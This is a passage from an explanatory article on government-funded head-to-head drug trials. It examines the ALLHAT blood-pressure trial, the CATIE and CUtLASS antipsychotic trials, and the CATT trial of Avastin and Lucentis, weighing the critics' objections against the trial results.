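Some other findings favored the newer drugs. Low potassium and new diabetes were more common with chlorthalidone. Earlier studies had raised fears that calcium channel blockers increase the risk of cancer, internal bleeding and death, but ALLHAT's results did not support those fears. However, lisinopril had a rare but dangerous side effect, a sudden swelling called angioedema. It affected 38 of the 9,054 patients on lisinopril, one of whom died, and 8 of the 15,255 on chlorthalidone.

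Furberg and colleagues concluded that thiazide-type diuretics are "superior in preventing 1 or more major forms of CVD" (cardiovascular disease), cost less and should be the first-line treatment. They wanted guideline writers and doctors to act on this, but prescribing changed less than many people expected.

### What the critics got right

The dispute became public within months. Pink Sheet's *ALLHAT Results Contradict Other Hypertension Trials* (2003) reported that two former ALLHAT investigators were publicly disputing the trial's conclusion. Curt Furberg, the first chair of the steering committee, later accused the drug industry of attacking the trial and discrediting its findings, according to KFF Health News. But some of the criticisms are sound.

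Franz Messerli and Michael Weber, hypertension specialists, objected that the investigators had found no difference between the drugs on the primary outcome and then based their conclusion on secondary outcomes, some of which could differ by chance. The investigators could answer that they had listed the secondary outcomes, including heart failure as a component, before the trial began. That rules out choosing favorable outcomes afterward, but the differences could still be due to chance.

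The size of each difference is a better guide. The heart failure gap between amlodipine and chlorthalidone is far too large to be luck, even after allowing for a dozen or more outcomes. The stroke gap between lisinopril and chlorthalidone could be luck, since its p-value (the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large) was 0.02, just above the trial's threshold of 0.0178.

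The objection therefore holds against the stroke finding and against calling diuretics "superior" without naming the disease. Amlodipine and chlorthalidone did not differ significantly on combined cardiovascular disease, even though that measure included heart failure. But the case for trying a diuretic first doesn't depend on the secondary outcomes. The drugs prevented heart attacks and deaths about equally well, the diuretic was much cheaper, and ALLHAT found no other benefit of the newer drugs large enough to justify their price.

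### Unequal blood pressure and awkward add-on drugs

Doctors aimed for the same blood pressure in every group, but the groups' pressures differed. Systolic pressure was higher with lisinopril than with chlorthalidone, by 3.1 mm Hg after one year and 2 mm Hg after five. With amlodipine, it was 1.6 mm Hg higher than with chlorthalidone after one year and 0.8 mm Hg higher after five. Chlorthalidone may therefore have done better on some outcomes only because it lowered pressure more.

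In one of two checks on this, Furberg and colleagues adjusted for blood pressure readings during the trial. The lisinopril results barely changed, with the relative risk of stroke falling from 1.15 to 1.12 and that of heart failure from 1.20 to 1.17. They acknowledged that occasional clinic readings measure a patient's usual pressure imprecisely, so the adjustment removes too little of its effect.

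They also used data from earlier studies, which suggest that a 2 to 3 mm Hg gap could raise the stroke rate by 6% to 12%, and that a 3 mm Hg gap could raise the risk of heart failure by 10% to 20%. By those estimates, the difference in blood pressure could explain much of lisinopril's 15% excess of strokes and perhaps all of its 19% excess of heart failure. It can't explain the 38% excess of heart failure with amlodipine, where the gap in pressure was much smaller.

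The stroke result also differed by race. Black patients had 40% more strokes on lisinopril than on chlorthalidone (confidence interval 17% to 68%), while in other patients the relative risk was 1.00 (0.85 to 1.17). The overall increase of 15% averages the two groups and describes neither well. ACE inhibitors tend to lower blood pressure less in black patients, and in ALLHAT their pressure was 4 mm Hg higher on lisinopril than on chlorthalidone. The investigators calculated that this difference would produce 13% to 16% more strokes, so it explains less than half of the 40% excess.

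Lisinopril's weaker effect on blood pressure was partly due to the trial's rules. Doctors often combine an ACE inhibitor such as lisinopril with a diuretic or a calcium channel blocker. ALLHAT could not offer those as standard add-ons, because mixing the types of drugs being tested would have blurred the comparison. Doctors were supposed to add atenolol, clonidine or reserpine instead. These work well with a diuretic, but critics pointed out that they act partly on the same hormone system as an ACE inhibitor, so adding them to one lowers blood pressure less. After five years, about 40% of patients in each group were taking one of the add-on drugs.

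The investigators conceded most of this. They called the lisinopril group's treatment "somewhat artificial" and accepted that it may have contributed to the higher blood pressure, especially in black patients. The rules allowed other drugs when there was a clinical reason, and by the fifth year about 16% of the lisinopril group were also taking a diuretic.

This objection is valid, and it limits what doctors can learn from the trial about combining drugs. Many patients need two or more drugs, and ALLHAT did not test the pairs that doctors would normally choose. John Flack, a medical professor at Wayne State University who has consulted for drug companies, called the search for the single best drug an "outdated question", according to KFF Health News. The investigators' advice to include a diuretic in every combination was also an inference, because they had not compared combinations with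 and without one. These limits do little to weaken the finding against amlodipine, since patients taking it had nearly the same blood pressure as the diuretic group and still had more heart failure.

### Was the heart failure real?

Some critics thought the clinic doctors who diagnosed heart failure had often been wrong. Swollen ankles are a common sign of heart failure, but amlodipine can cause swelling in people with healthy hearts, and a diuretic relieves swelling whatever the cause. So even doctors who didn't know which drug a patient was taking could diagnose too many cases in the amlodipine group and too few in the diuretic group.

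The difference persisted among severe cases, which suggests that was not the whole explanation. Heart failure that led to a hospital stay or death affected 8.4% of the amlodipine group and 6.5% of the chlorthalidone group within six years, a relative risk of 1.35 (1.21 to 1.50). In a small first check of the diagnoses, a committee agreed with the clinic doctors in 33 of 39 hospital cases. In a later, more thorough check, independent reviewers who did not know the patients' treatment reassessed the heart failure hospitalizations and confirmed the result for each drug, according to *ALLHAT findings revisited in the context of subsequent analyses* (2009).

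The evidence against lisinopril is weaker. Hospitalized or fatal heart failure was only 10% more common with lisinopril than with the diuretic, and the confidence interval for the relative risk, 0.98 to 1.23, includes no difference.

A related objection is harder to dismiss, because rechecking the diagnoses can't settle it. Many patients had probably been taking a diuretic before the trial, and it may have been controlling undetected mild heart failure. Patients assigned to chlorthalidone stayed on a diuretic, while those assigned to the other drugs stopped theirs abruptly. The resulting heart failure would be real, but it would be caused more by stopping the old drug than by any fault in the new one.

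In the doxazosin comparison, most of the difference appeared in the first year, as expected if withdrawal were the cause, but the gap kept widening afterward, which withdrawal alone would not easily explain. Withdrawal probably accounts for some of the early cases, so the ALLHAT figures may overstate the risk for a patient who has never taken a diuretic.

### New diabetes

Chlorthalidone raised blood sugar, as doctors had feared. Among patients who began without diabetes and had a fasting test four years later, 11.6% of the chlorthalidone group had blood sugar in the diabetic range, compared with 9.8% on amlodipine and 8.1% on lisinopril. Fewer than half of the eligible patients had the test, so these figures are approximate. Critics argued that diabetes damages the heart and arteries so slowly that a five-year trial would miss most of the harm.

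Furberg and colleagues replied that the chlorthalidone group had no more cardiovascular disease or deaths than the others, despite the higher blood sugar. The 2009 reassessment went further and concluded that diabetes associated with thiazides does not increase cardiovascular disease. It based this on a relative risk of 0.96 for patients in the chlorthalidone group who developed diabetes, with a printed interval of 0.88 to 2.42. Those numbers are inconsistent, because an interval like that normally surrounds an estimate of about 1.46, so at least one of them is probably a misprint. If the interval is correct, the data are compatible with more than double the risk and can't support such a firm conclusion.

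The critics were right that the diuretic causes some extra diabetes, but as the investigators argued, this did not cancel its benefits during the trial. When the trial ended, it was still unknown whether it would do so over decades.

Another limit is that ALLHAT tested chlorthalidone, while most American doctors who prescribed a thiazide-type diuretic used a related drug, hydrochlorothiazide. The investigators inferred from other trials that their results apply to the whole class. A later publicly funded trial tested that assumption by comparing the two drugs directly.

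### An Australian trial and the years after ALLHAT

Soon after ALLHAT, the second Australian National Blood Pressure Study (ANBP2) concluded the opposite, that an ACE inhibitor is a better first choice than a diuretic. *ALLHAT says diuretics are better; ANBP2 says ACEs are better* (Vidt, 2004) suggests that the two trials' results may differ less than their conclusions. Donald Vidt was not neutral, since he had been an ALLHAT investigator and belonged to the committee behind the US blood pressure guidelines.

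ALLHAT's leaders made a similar argument in a 2004 reply to their critics, which Richard Sadovsky summarized for family doctors. They pointed out that the Australian trial's upper confidence limits leave room for ALLHAT's results to be correct. The trials therefore don't flatly contradict each other, but this doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

The disagreement is smaller in ALLHAT's figures for patients who were not black, who are probably the better match for Australia. In that group, lisinopril and chlorthalidone had the same stroke rate, and combined cardiovascular disease was only 6% more common with lisinopril (interval 0% to 13%), despite the awkward add-on drugs. A Swedish trial that compared ACE inhibitors with diuretics and beta-blockers found no significant difference in coronary disease, stroke, heart failure or deaths, though its patients and doctors knew which drugs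 they were using. For most patients, the choice between an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic probably makes little difference to these outcomes, though the evidence for preferring the diuretic is stronger in black patients.

Researchers have since followed ALLHAT's patients through death records and data from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. The first long-term analysis covered 8 to 13 years after patients joined, according to *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension Receiving a Diuretic, ACE Inhibitor*. *Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality* (Du, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) reports its main results. Cardiovascular deaths did not differ significantly between the original groups. This is somewhat reassuring about diabetes in the chlorthalidone group, because its effects had more time to appear. Heart failure was still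 more common in the amlodipine group than in the chlorthalidone group, but by 12% (interval 2% to 22%) instead of 38%. Deaths from stroke were 20% more common in the lisinopril group than in the chlorthalidone group (1% to 41%).

The differences may have shrunk because patients no longer had to stay on their assigned drugs. Du and colleagues examined 8,007 patients who were still alive and had Medicare drug coverage in 2007. By then, 68% of those from the chlorthalidone group were taking a diuretic, compared with 63% from the amlodipine group and 64% from the lisinopril group. Follow-up this late can reveal lasting effects of the first few years of treatment, but it no longer compares one drug with another.

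Du and colleagues therefore also grouped patients by the drugs they were actually taking between 2007 and 2017. Those on an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug were 26% more likely to die than those on a diuretic without either of the newer types (interval 9% to 45%). But this comparison was not randomized, and doctors often choose ACE inhibitors for patients with heart disease, kidney disease or diabetes. Such patients die sooner on average whichever drug they take. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure but warned that others may remain. The 26% is therefore much weaker evidence against ACE inhibitors than the results of the trial itself.

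## CATIE and CUtLASS: older and newer antipsychotics in ordinary care

CATIE, the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness, compared an old schizophrenia drug with four newer ones in the United States between 2001 and 2004. CUtLASS, a smaller British trial that began in 1999, compared the older drugs as a group with the newer ones. Both research teams expected the newer drugs to do better. In CATIE, the newer drug olanzapine did best, but the old drug did about as well as the other three. In CUtLASS, patients who started on an older drug did slightly better than those who started on a newer one, though the difference may have been due to chance.

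### What CATIE compared

Schizophrenia causes hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking. It often also causes negative symptoms, a loss of emotion, interest and expression. First-generation antipsychotics, sold since the 1950s, work best against hallucinations and delusions. They often cause stiffness, tremor and restlessness, and years of treatment can lead to tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements that may be permanent. Second-generation drugs were expected to cause fewer movement problems and control symptoms better.

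The newer drugs had about 90% of the US market, according to the main report of CATIE's results, *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005). The National Institute of Mental Health, the US agency that funded the $42.6 million trial, said in its press release on the results that the newer drugs cost roughly ten times as much as the older ones (NIMH, 2005).

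The trial enrolled 1,493 patients at 57 sites, including university clinics, state agencies, veterans' hospitals and private practices. On average, patients were 41 years old and had first taken an antipsychotic 14 years earlier. The investigators excluded people in their first episode of schizophrenia and those whose severe symptoms had persisted despite proper treatment with one of the study drugs. They assigned patients at random to perphenazine, a first-generation drug, or to olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone or ziprasidone, and followed them for up to 18 months. They added ziprasidone only in January 2002, because the FDA had not approved it when the trial began.

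Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. All the capsules looked the same, and doctors could prescribe one to four a day. Patients have to take quetiapine and ziprasidone twice a day, so half of those on the other drugs also took theirs twice a day to keep the schedule from revealing the drug.

The drugs' makers donated supplies and advised on the dose of their own products, but had no other part in the design or analysis. Many of the investigators had received research money or fees from those companies. Any bias from those ties would have favored the newer drugs, as would the investigators' own expectations. Lieberman and Stroup (2011), in *The NIMH-CATIE Schizophrenia Study*, recall that the team hypothesized that perphenazine would be inferior.

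### Counting how long patients kept their drug

Antipsychotic trials usually measure symptoms on a rating scale. CATIE's primary outcome was instead the time until a patient stopped the assigned drug for any reason. Lieberman and colleagues chose it because patients with schizophrenia often stop or change their medication, which is a major problem in treating them. Unlike a symptom scale, this measure also reflects how patients and doctors weigh benefits against harms. Someone may leave a drug that controls their hallucinations because they have gained 30 pounds, or stay on a weaker one that they tolerate well.

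But not everyone who stops a drug does so because it has failed. Kraemer, Glick and Klein (2009), in *Clinical Trials Design Lessons From the CATIE Study*, objected that the trial had no common rules for when a doctor should stop a drug. Patients also knew they could switch to another drug in a later phase, which may have led some to stop early in the hope of something better. Of the 1,061 patients who stopped, 428 did so by their own decision, a category that doesn't separate dissatisfaction with the drug from dissatisfaction with the study.

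Lieberman and Stroup replied that patients who drop out or skip their medicine in everyday practice often do so because of symptoms or side effects, even if nobody records that as the reason. In CATIE, patients who stopped had a lower quality of life than those who finished, and their quality of life had fallen since they joined. This suggests that patients who stopped were usually doing badly, although it doesn't prove that the drug was the cause.

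The measure also misses harms that patients don't notice. A drug can raise blood sugar or cholesterol for years before the patient feels any effect, and a patient who feels well has no reason to stop taking it. Investigators therefore have to report such harms separately.

### Olanzapine first, perphenazine in the middle

Most patients stopped their first drug within 18 months, whichever it was. The table gives the results from Lieberman and colleagues.

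| Drug | Stopped for any reason | Median months before stopping | Stopped for lack of effect | Stopped for side effects | Gained more than 7% in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64% | 9.2 | 15% | 19% | 30% |
| Risperidone | 74% | 4.8 | 27% | 10% | 14% |
| Perphenazine (older) | 75% | 5.6 | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| Ziprasidone | 79% | 3.5 | 24% | 15% | 7% |
| Quetiapine | 82% | 4.6 | 28% | 15% | 16% |

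Olanzapine's advantage over quetiapine and risperidone was statistically significant. Fewer of its patients were hospitalized because their illness worsened (11%, compared with 15% to 20% on the other drugs). At any given time, patients on olanzapine were 22% less likely to stop than those on perphenazine (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.96). The p-value for that difference was 0.021, which would have been statistically significant in a trial of two drugs, but CATIE required 0.017 or less because it compared several newer drugs with perphenazine.

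Olanzapine, a newer drug, was therefore probably better than the older perphenazine at keeping patients on treatment. Patients also stopped olanzapine for lack of effect at about half the rate for perphenazine, and that difference did pass the stricter threshold.

Olanzapine's advantage came with the worst metabolic effects. Patients taking it gained an average of two pounds a month. Their cholesterol, triglycerides (another blood fat) and long-term blood sugar rose more than with any other drug tested. These changes can lead to diabetes and heart disease. Patients on perphenazine and ziprasidone lost a little weight on average.

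Rating scales showed no significant differences in movement problems among the five drugs, contrary to what most psychiatrists would have predicted. But 8% of the perphenazine group stopped because of movement problems, compared with 2% to 4% in the other groups.

### What the price difference bought

The investigators also added up the cost of each patient's drugs, hospital stays and other care over the whole trial. Patients who started on perphenazine cost $300 to $600 a month less than those who started on a newer drug, a saving of 20% to 30%. Spending on hospitals and clinics did not differ significantly, so the saving came from the drug's price. While patients were still on their first drug, total care cost $960 a month with perphenazine, including about $50 for the drug, and $1,404 with olanzapine, including about $545 for the drug.

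The cost analysis also rated each patient's health on a single scale that combined symptoms and side effects, and no newer drug did significantly better than perphenazine. In *CATIE and CUtLASS* (2008), Shôn Lewis, who led the British trial, and Jeffrey Lieberman, who led the American one, conclude that perphenazine was cheaper and no less effective than the newer drugs as a group.

Most patients who started on perphenazine later moved to a newer drug, so the analysis compares initial drug choices, not 18 months of treatment with each drug. The saving also depended on patents. Risperidone was available as a cheap generic by 2011, which would have reduced perphenazine's price advantage over it.

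### Did CATIE show that the drugs were equal?

CATIE was a superiority trial, so its non-significant results did not prove the drugs equal, which was the main point of the critique by Kraemer and colleagues. NIMH's press release nevertheless described perphenazine as "equally effective as three of the newer medications." A New York Times editorial, which Lieberman and Stroup quote, concluded that the country was wasting billions of dollars on drugs that had never been proved better than cheaper ones.

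They argued that the investigators had asked too many questions of too few patients. For ethical reasons, the 231 patients who already had tardive dyskinesia could receive only the newer drugs, not perphenazine. The trial added ziprasidone after about 40% of patients had enrolled. As a result, the perphenazine group had 261 patients and the ziprasidone group 185, while the other three groups had 336 to 341 each.

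The critique's figures of 270 patients per group for superiority and 362 for equivalence apply to a simple trial of two drugs at one site. Both would be higher for a trial of five drugs with many possible pairings. CATIE was designed to detect a difference of 12 percentage points in the share of patients who stopped taking their assigned drug. Lieberman and colleagues had themselves reported that the trial had a 76% chance of detecting a difference of that size from perphenazine, and only a 58% chance in comparisons with ziprasidone. Trials usually aim for at least 80%.

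The large number of sites made this worse. Even with the smallest sites excluded, the median site had only 28 patients, and no site had patients in every combination of drug and subgroup. Kraemer and colleagues point out that this made it impossible to check whether the drugs' ranking varied between clinics.

Lieberman and Stroup called the lack of power to show non-inferiority the "more cogent" of the criticisms they discussed, but argued that any advantage the trial had missed must be small. The confidence intervals in the 2005 paper allow a rough check of this. The table below converts them from hazard ratios into the share of patients who would stop each newer drug within 18 months if 75% stopped perphenazine. It assumes that the ratio between the two stopping rates stays constant.

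| Newer drug | Stopping rate relative to perphenazine (95% interval) | Share who would stop, compared with 75% on perphenazine |
|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 0.78 (0.63–0.96) | 58% to 74% |
| Risperidone | 1.00 (0.82–1.23) | 68% to 82% |
| Ziprasidone | 1.11 (0.86–1.43) | 70% to 86% |
| Quetiapine | 1.14 (0.93–1.39) | 72% to 85% |

Compared with perphenazine, risperidone could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points better to about 7 points worse, ziprasidone from about 5 better to 11 worse, and quetiapine from about 3 better to 10 worse. If the investigators had set an equivalence margin of 12 points in advance, all three drugs would have met it, though ziprasidone only just. None would have met a margin of 5 points. Kraemer and colleagues are therefore right that CATIE did not strictly prove equivalence, but it would be wrong to call the perphenazine results inconclusive, because they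 rule out a large advantage for three drugs that cost about ten times as much.

Kraemer and colleagues also suggested counting only the patients who stopped because the drug had failed. In the published figures, 39% of all patients stopped because their drug did not work or caused side effects, about half the 74% who stopped for any reason. The rate was 33% for olanzapine, 38% for risperidone, 39% for ziprasidone, 41% for perphenazine and 43% for quetiapine. This count is crude, because patients who left early for other reasons had less time in which the drug could fail. Olanzapine still had the lowest rate, and perphenazine's was close to those of the other three drugs.

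Excluding patients with tardive dyskinesia did not bias CATIE's comparisons with perphenazine because, as Lieberman explained in *Dr. Lieberman and Colleagues Reply*, the investigators left these patients out of every group in those comparisons. But CATIE can't show how perphenazine compares with the newer drugs in people who already have the condition. It also couldn't determine how often each drug causes tardive dyskinesia, because the condition usually takes years to develop. Lewis and Lieberman acknowledge that neither CATIE nor CUtLASS was large enough to answer that question, and the risk of tardive dyskinesia remains the most serious medical argument against the older drugs.

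### Doses and earlier treatment

Another objection, raised in *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter to the American Journal of Psychiatry, was that the doses of three newer drugs (quetiapine, ziprasidone and risperidone) were too low. Lieberman replied that the team had based its doses on the FDA-approved labels and ordinary practice, then discussed them with each manufacturer. Heres and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for biased company trials, in which the rival drug's maker suggests the dose. Lieberman also knew of no published data clearly showing that higher doses were more effective.

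The 2005 paper compares the trial's average doses with those American doctors were prescribing for schizophrenia at the time. Risperidone patients took about the usual amount (3.9 mg a day, compared with 3.8 mg), and ziprasidone patients took slightly less than usual (113 mg, compared with 125 mg). Quetiapine and olanzapine patients took about 40% more than usual. Olanzapine patients averaged 20 mg a day instead of 14 mg and could take up to 30 mg, which may have improved the drug's results and worsened its side effects. Perphenazine patients took doses at the low end of the recommended range, which probably reduced their movement problems.

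The letter's other complaint was that patients assigned to olanzapine were the least likely to have to change antipsychotics, which is risky for someone who is fairly stable. Before the trial, about half of them were taking either their assigned drug or no antipsychotic, compared with 45% of the risperidone group, 35% of the quetiapine group and 30% of the ziprasidone group.

This may have exaggerated olanzapine's lead, but it can't explain why perphenazine did so well. In the perphenazine group, 28% had been taking no antipsychotic, and few if any of the others can have been taking perphenazine already, so nearly three-quarters had to switch drugs. If switching worsened results, it worsened perphenazine's about as much as any newer drug's. Lieberman and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for earlier treatment. According to Lewis and Lieberman, patients who switched from a newer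 drug to perphenazine did no worse than those who switched to another newer drug.

### The trouble with haloperidol

Earlier trials had often found the newer drugs clearly better, especially at avoiding movement problems. CATIE's investigators attributed this to the comparison drug, which in most of those trials was haloperidol, a powerful first-generation drug that is especially likely to cause stiffness and tremor. *Study samples key to assessing risk*, a letter to Current Psychiatry by Rosenheck, Stroup, Keefe and colleagues, argued that the doses had been high, often above FDA-approved levels. Few of the trials had given patients anticholinergics, drugs that prevent such side effects.

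A high dose of haloperidol can also make a rival drug look better at treating symptoms. A patient whose face and movements have stiffened may seem to lack emotion and interest, and a psychiatrist could record this as negative symptoms. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that the newer drugs' apparent advantage against negative symptoms may come partly from causing fewer movement problems, rather than from a direct effect on the illness.

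The choice of patients may have added to the bias. Rosenheck and colleagues point out that many of the companies' FDA approval trials excluded people who had already taken the new drug but not those who had taken older ones. The trials were therefore more likely to include patients who had already done badly on an older drug.

CATIE's investigators chose perphenazine because it is less potent than haloperidol and causes fewer movement problems, but is less sedating than the least potent older drugs. Lieberman described the aim as giving the first-generation drugs "the fairest chance." Critics could answer that this choice of comparator also affected the result. The choice was reasonable for doctors deciding whether an older drug could replace a newer one, because they would choose a well-tolerated older drug at a moderate dose. But the result is weak evidence about patients who take haloperidol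 at high doses.

An earlier trial at American veterans' hospitals came closer to isolating the problem by comparing olanzapine with haloperidol in 309 patients, using flexible doses and preventive anticholinergics. After a year, olanzapine had no advantage in symptoms, stiffness and tremor, quality of life or keeping patients on treatment. It caused less restlessness and improved thinking, but led to weight gain and higher costs. This fits the investigators' explanation, because much of olanzapine's usual advantage disappeared when doctors used haloperidol more carefully.

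### CUtLASS: a British test by class

The British trial addressed a more practical question, whether a psychiatrist should try an older or a newer drug next when a patient's current one is working poorly or causing side effects. *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effect on Quality of Life* (Jones, Barnes and colleagues, 2006) reports the results for 227 patients at 14 community psychiatric services in England. The National Health Service paid for the trial through its Health Technology Assessment programme, with no drug company money.

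The psychiatrist picked one older and one newer drug that would suit the patient, who was then randomly assigned to one of them. Patients and doctors knew which drug was assigned, but the interviewers who assessed the patients did not. The primary outcome was the patient's score over one year on the Quality of Life Scale, which covers things like friendships, work and motivation.

Jones and colleagues expected the newer drugs to raise that score by 5 points more than the older ones, the smallest difference they considered clinically meaningful. Instead, patients who started on an older drug scored 1.7 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 points higher to 1.1 points lower. When the researchers filled in missing data with statistical estimates, the difference was 2.5 points, with an interval from 6.2 points higher to 1.2 points lower. Symptom results also tended to favor the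 older drugs. Movement problems did not differ significantly, and patients showed no clear preference for either type of drug.

Both intervals include zero, so the trial did not show that the older drugs were better. But neither interval comes near the 5-point advantage the investigators had predicted for the newer drugs, so Jones and colleagues rejected the idea that their finding was a null result. They had decided against an equivalence trial because doctors were already moving to the more expensive drugs, and they thought the important question was whether those drugs improved outcomes enough to justify the extra cost.

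The trial recruited only about 40% of the patients planned, according to the project's official report, *Randomised controlled trials of conventional antipsychotic versus new atypical drugs* (Lewis, Davies and colleagues, 2006). Many psychiatrists had come to prefer the newer drugs and did not want to risk a patient getting an older one. The trial still had a 75% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, because patients' scores at the start predicted their later scores better than expected. But the patients whom psychiatrists were willing to refer may not have been typical.

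*Antipsychotics equivalent?* (Current Psychiatry, 2007) raised a more damaging problem. It calculated from the published figures that 51 of the 118 patients assigned to an older drug (43%) were taking a newer one by the end of the year. Some patients also switched the other way. Switching makes the two groups more alike and could hide a real difference between the drugs. Jones and colleagues ran a separate analysis of the first 12 weeks, excluding patients who had already switched. The older drugs were 3 points ahead (interval from 6.7 points ahead to 0.6 behind), so early switching does not seem to have hidden an advantage for the newer drugs. Over the full year, the trial mainly shows what happens when a patient starts with an older drug and can change later.

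The 12-week comparison may have favored the older drugs. *Antipsychotics equivalent?* points out that about four in five patients had been taking an older drug before the trial, so those assigned to a newer one more often had to switch types. The older drugs' lead was largest at 12 weeks. The newer drugs were slightly ahead at 26 weeks, and the older ones led again by about 2 points at one year. Random variation could also produce this pattern.

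The choice of drugs was also disputed. Nearly half of the patients in the older group started on sulpiride, which some psychiatrists believe causes fewer movement problems than other first-generation drugs and which was not available in the United States. Only 8 of the 118 started on haloperidol. Jones and colleagues replied that a systematic review had found no evidence that sulpiride was unusually good. Eli Lilly, the maker of olanzapine, objected to comparing the newer drugs as a group, according to PharmaTimes' *Study says new schizophrenia drugs no better than old* (2006). The objection has some merit because olanzapine stood out from the other newer drugs in CATIE. But 50 of the 109 patients in CUtLASS's newer group started on olanzapine, so the group's result did not reflect the weaker drugs alone.

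Jones and colleagues also argued that their method could detect a real advantage, because a sister trial with the same design found one for clozapine. *Antipsychotics equivalent?* reports that clozapine significantly reduced symptoms in that trial of 136 patients, but its advantage on the Quality of Life Scale, the primary outcome in both trials, was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The sister trial is therefore weaker evidence for their argument than it first appears.

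In Britain, average care over the year cost £18,800 for patients who started on an older drug and £20,100 for those who started on a newer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Antipsychotics accounted for only 2% to 4% of those totals, and hospital stays for most of the rest. A cheaper drug could therefore save much less per patient than it did in the United States.

### What the pooled trials add

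A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, so it can detect smaller differences than any single trial can. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht, Komossa and colleagues, 2009) pooled 78 trials of the newer drugs, with 13,558 patients in total. It measured symptoms on a scale from 30 to 210. CATIE's patients averaged about 76 on this scale when they joined.

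Olanzapine did better than risperidone by 1.9 points, quetiapine by 3.7, aripiprazole by 5.0 and ziprasidone by 8.3, which supports its first place in CATIE. The main findings held when the researchers left out trials designed, like CATIE, to reflect everyday practice, so the agreement doesn't depend on CATIE's own results. Risperidone also did better than quetiapine and ziprasidone, by 3.2 and 4.6 points. CATIE didn't find those differences, possibly because it was too small.

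Companies had sponsored 49 of the 78 trials, yet Leucht and colleagues found almost no sign that sponsorship changed the results. This is compatible with the earlier finding that each maker's drug beat its rivals, because the earlier study scored the conclusions in the abstracts, while the meta-analysis used the same symptom scale for every trial, whatever the sponsor had chosen to emphasize. Sponsorship did seem to matter in one comparison, between clozapine and risperidone. Unpublished trials could also have skewed the results, although the researchers' statistical checks detected no such effect.

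Leucht and colleagues summarize another recent meta-analysis, which compared newer antipsychotics with first-generation drugs. Clozapine (by 0.52 standard deviations), amisulpride (0.31), olanzapine (0.28) and risperidone (0.13) reduced symptoms more than the older drugs did. Quetiapine, ziprasidone, aripiprazole and zotepine were no better. CATIE's results for olanzapine, quetiapine and ziprasidone fit this pattern. Risperidone's small advantage would amount to about 2 points on the symptom scale, which a trial of CATIE's size could easily miss.

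CUtLASS fits less well. If the pooled averages applied to the mix of newer drugs that its patients started on, the newer group should have ended the year about 3 points better on the symptom scale. It ended 2.3 points worse, with an interval from 5.2 points worse to 0.6 points better, which excludes the expected gain. Switching between the two types of drug could have shrunk the difference, or the pooled averages may be too favorable to the newer drugs. Leucht and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over older drugs may partly reflect trials that chose a poor comparator, gave the wrong dose of it or didn't add drugs to prevent its side effects. Pooling more trials makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias that many of them share.

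The 2009 head-to-head analysis included only trials found in searches that ended in 2007, so it leaves out later trials and drugs. It also provides little evidence on first-time treatment. Only five of its trials covered first episodes, and they found no differences among the newer antipsychotics. CATIE excluded first-episode patients, and they made up about one in nine patients in CUtLASS.

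## Other public comparisons, including those the newer drug won

Governments have paid for other head-to-head trials since ALLHAT and CATIE, with mixed results. The five described here were reported between 2011 and 2026. A cheap eye drug matched an expensive one, two old diuretics did about equally well, and a standard epilepsy drug remained the first choice over two newer ones. In a diabetes trial, a newer drug was among the best, but the investigators had left out a class that later became important. The latest trial found one of two modern blood thinners clearly better than the other. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often public trials overturn a ranking.

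### One company, two eye drugs

Age-related macular degeneration is the leading cause of blindness in older Americans. In its "wet" form, abnormal blood vessels leak into the central part of the retina and destroy the sharp vision used for reading and recognizing faces. Genentech makes two drugs that stop these vessels from growing. The FDA approved Avastin (bevacizumab) for colon cancer in 2004 and Lucentis (ranibizumab), which Genentech designed for the eye, in 2006. While waiting for Lucentis, eye doctors began injecting small doses of Avastin, and many saw their patients improve, according to the National Eye Institute's *NIH study finds Avastin and Lucentis are equally effective* (2011).

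A dose of Lucentis cost about $2,000 and a dose of Avastin about $50. Genentech had little reason to compare them, because if they worked equally well, doctors could switch from its expensive drug to its cheap one. Medicare officials estimated that treating one year's new patients would cost $1.2 billion a year with Lucentis and $60 million with Avastin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genentech not swayed on eye drug*. The company declined to help pay for a trial, and Noonan (2007) reports that it refused to supply either drug.

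The National Eye Institute, a US government agency, paid for the trial instead. CATT, the Comparison of Age-related Macular Degeneration Treatments Trials, reported on 1,185 patients at 43 American centers. The investigators randomly assigned them to one of the two drugs, given either monthly or only when the eye showed signs of active disease. The primary outcome was the one-year change in the number of letters a patient could read on an eye chart.

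CATT was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 5 letters, or one line on the eye chart. Because four groups make six pairs, the investigators used a 99.2% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%. Patients who had monthly injections gained 8.5 letters on Lucentis and 8.0 on Avastin. Those treated as needed gained 6.8 and 5.9. For both schedules, the whole interval for the difference between the drugs was within 5 letters in either direction. CATT therefore showed equivalence by a standard its investigators had set in advance, which neither ALLHAT nor CATIE did.

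Martin, Maguire and colleagues (2012) report in *Ranibizumab and Bevacizumab for Treatment of Neovascular Age-related Macular Degeneration* that after two years, Avastin patients had gained an average of 1.4 fewer letters than Lucentis patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 fewer to 0.8 more. Lucentis dried out the retina more often, but this made little difference to what patients could see. The meta-analysis *Anti-vascular endothelial growth factor for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* pooled eight trials of the two drugs with 3,140 patients and found a difference of about half a letter after one year, which could easily be due to chance.

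The treating doctors almost never knew which drug a patient was getting, but patients could find out from insurance documents, which named Lucentis but not Avastin. At the end of the trial, 48% of Lucentis patients and 25% of Avastin patients correctly said which drug they had received. If patients expected more from the expensive drug, this knowledge should have helped Lucentis.

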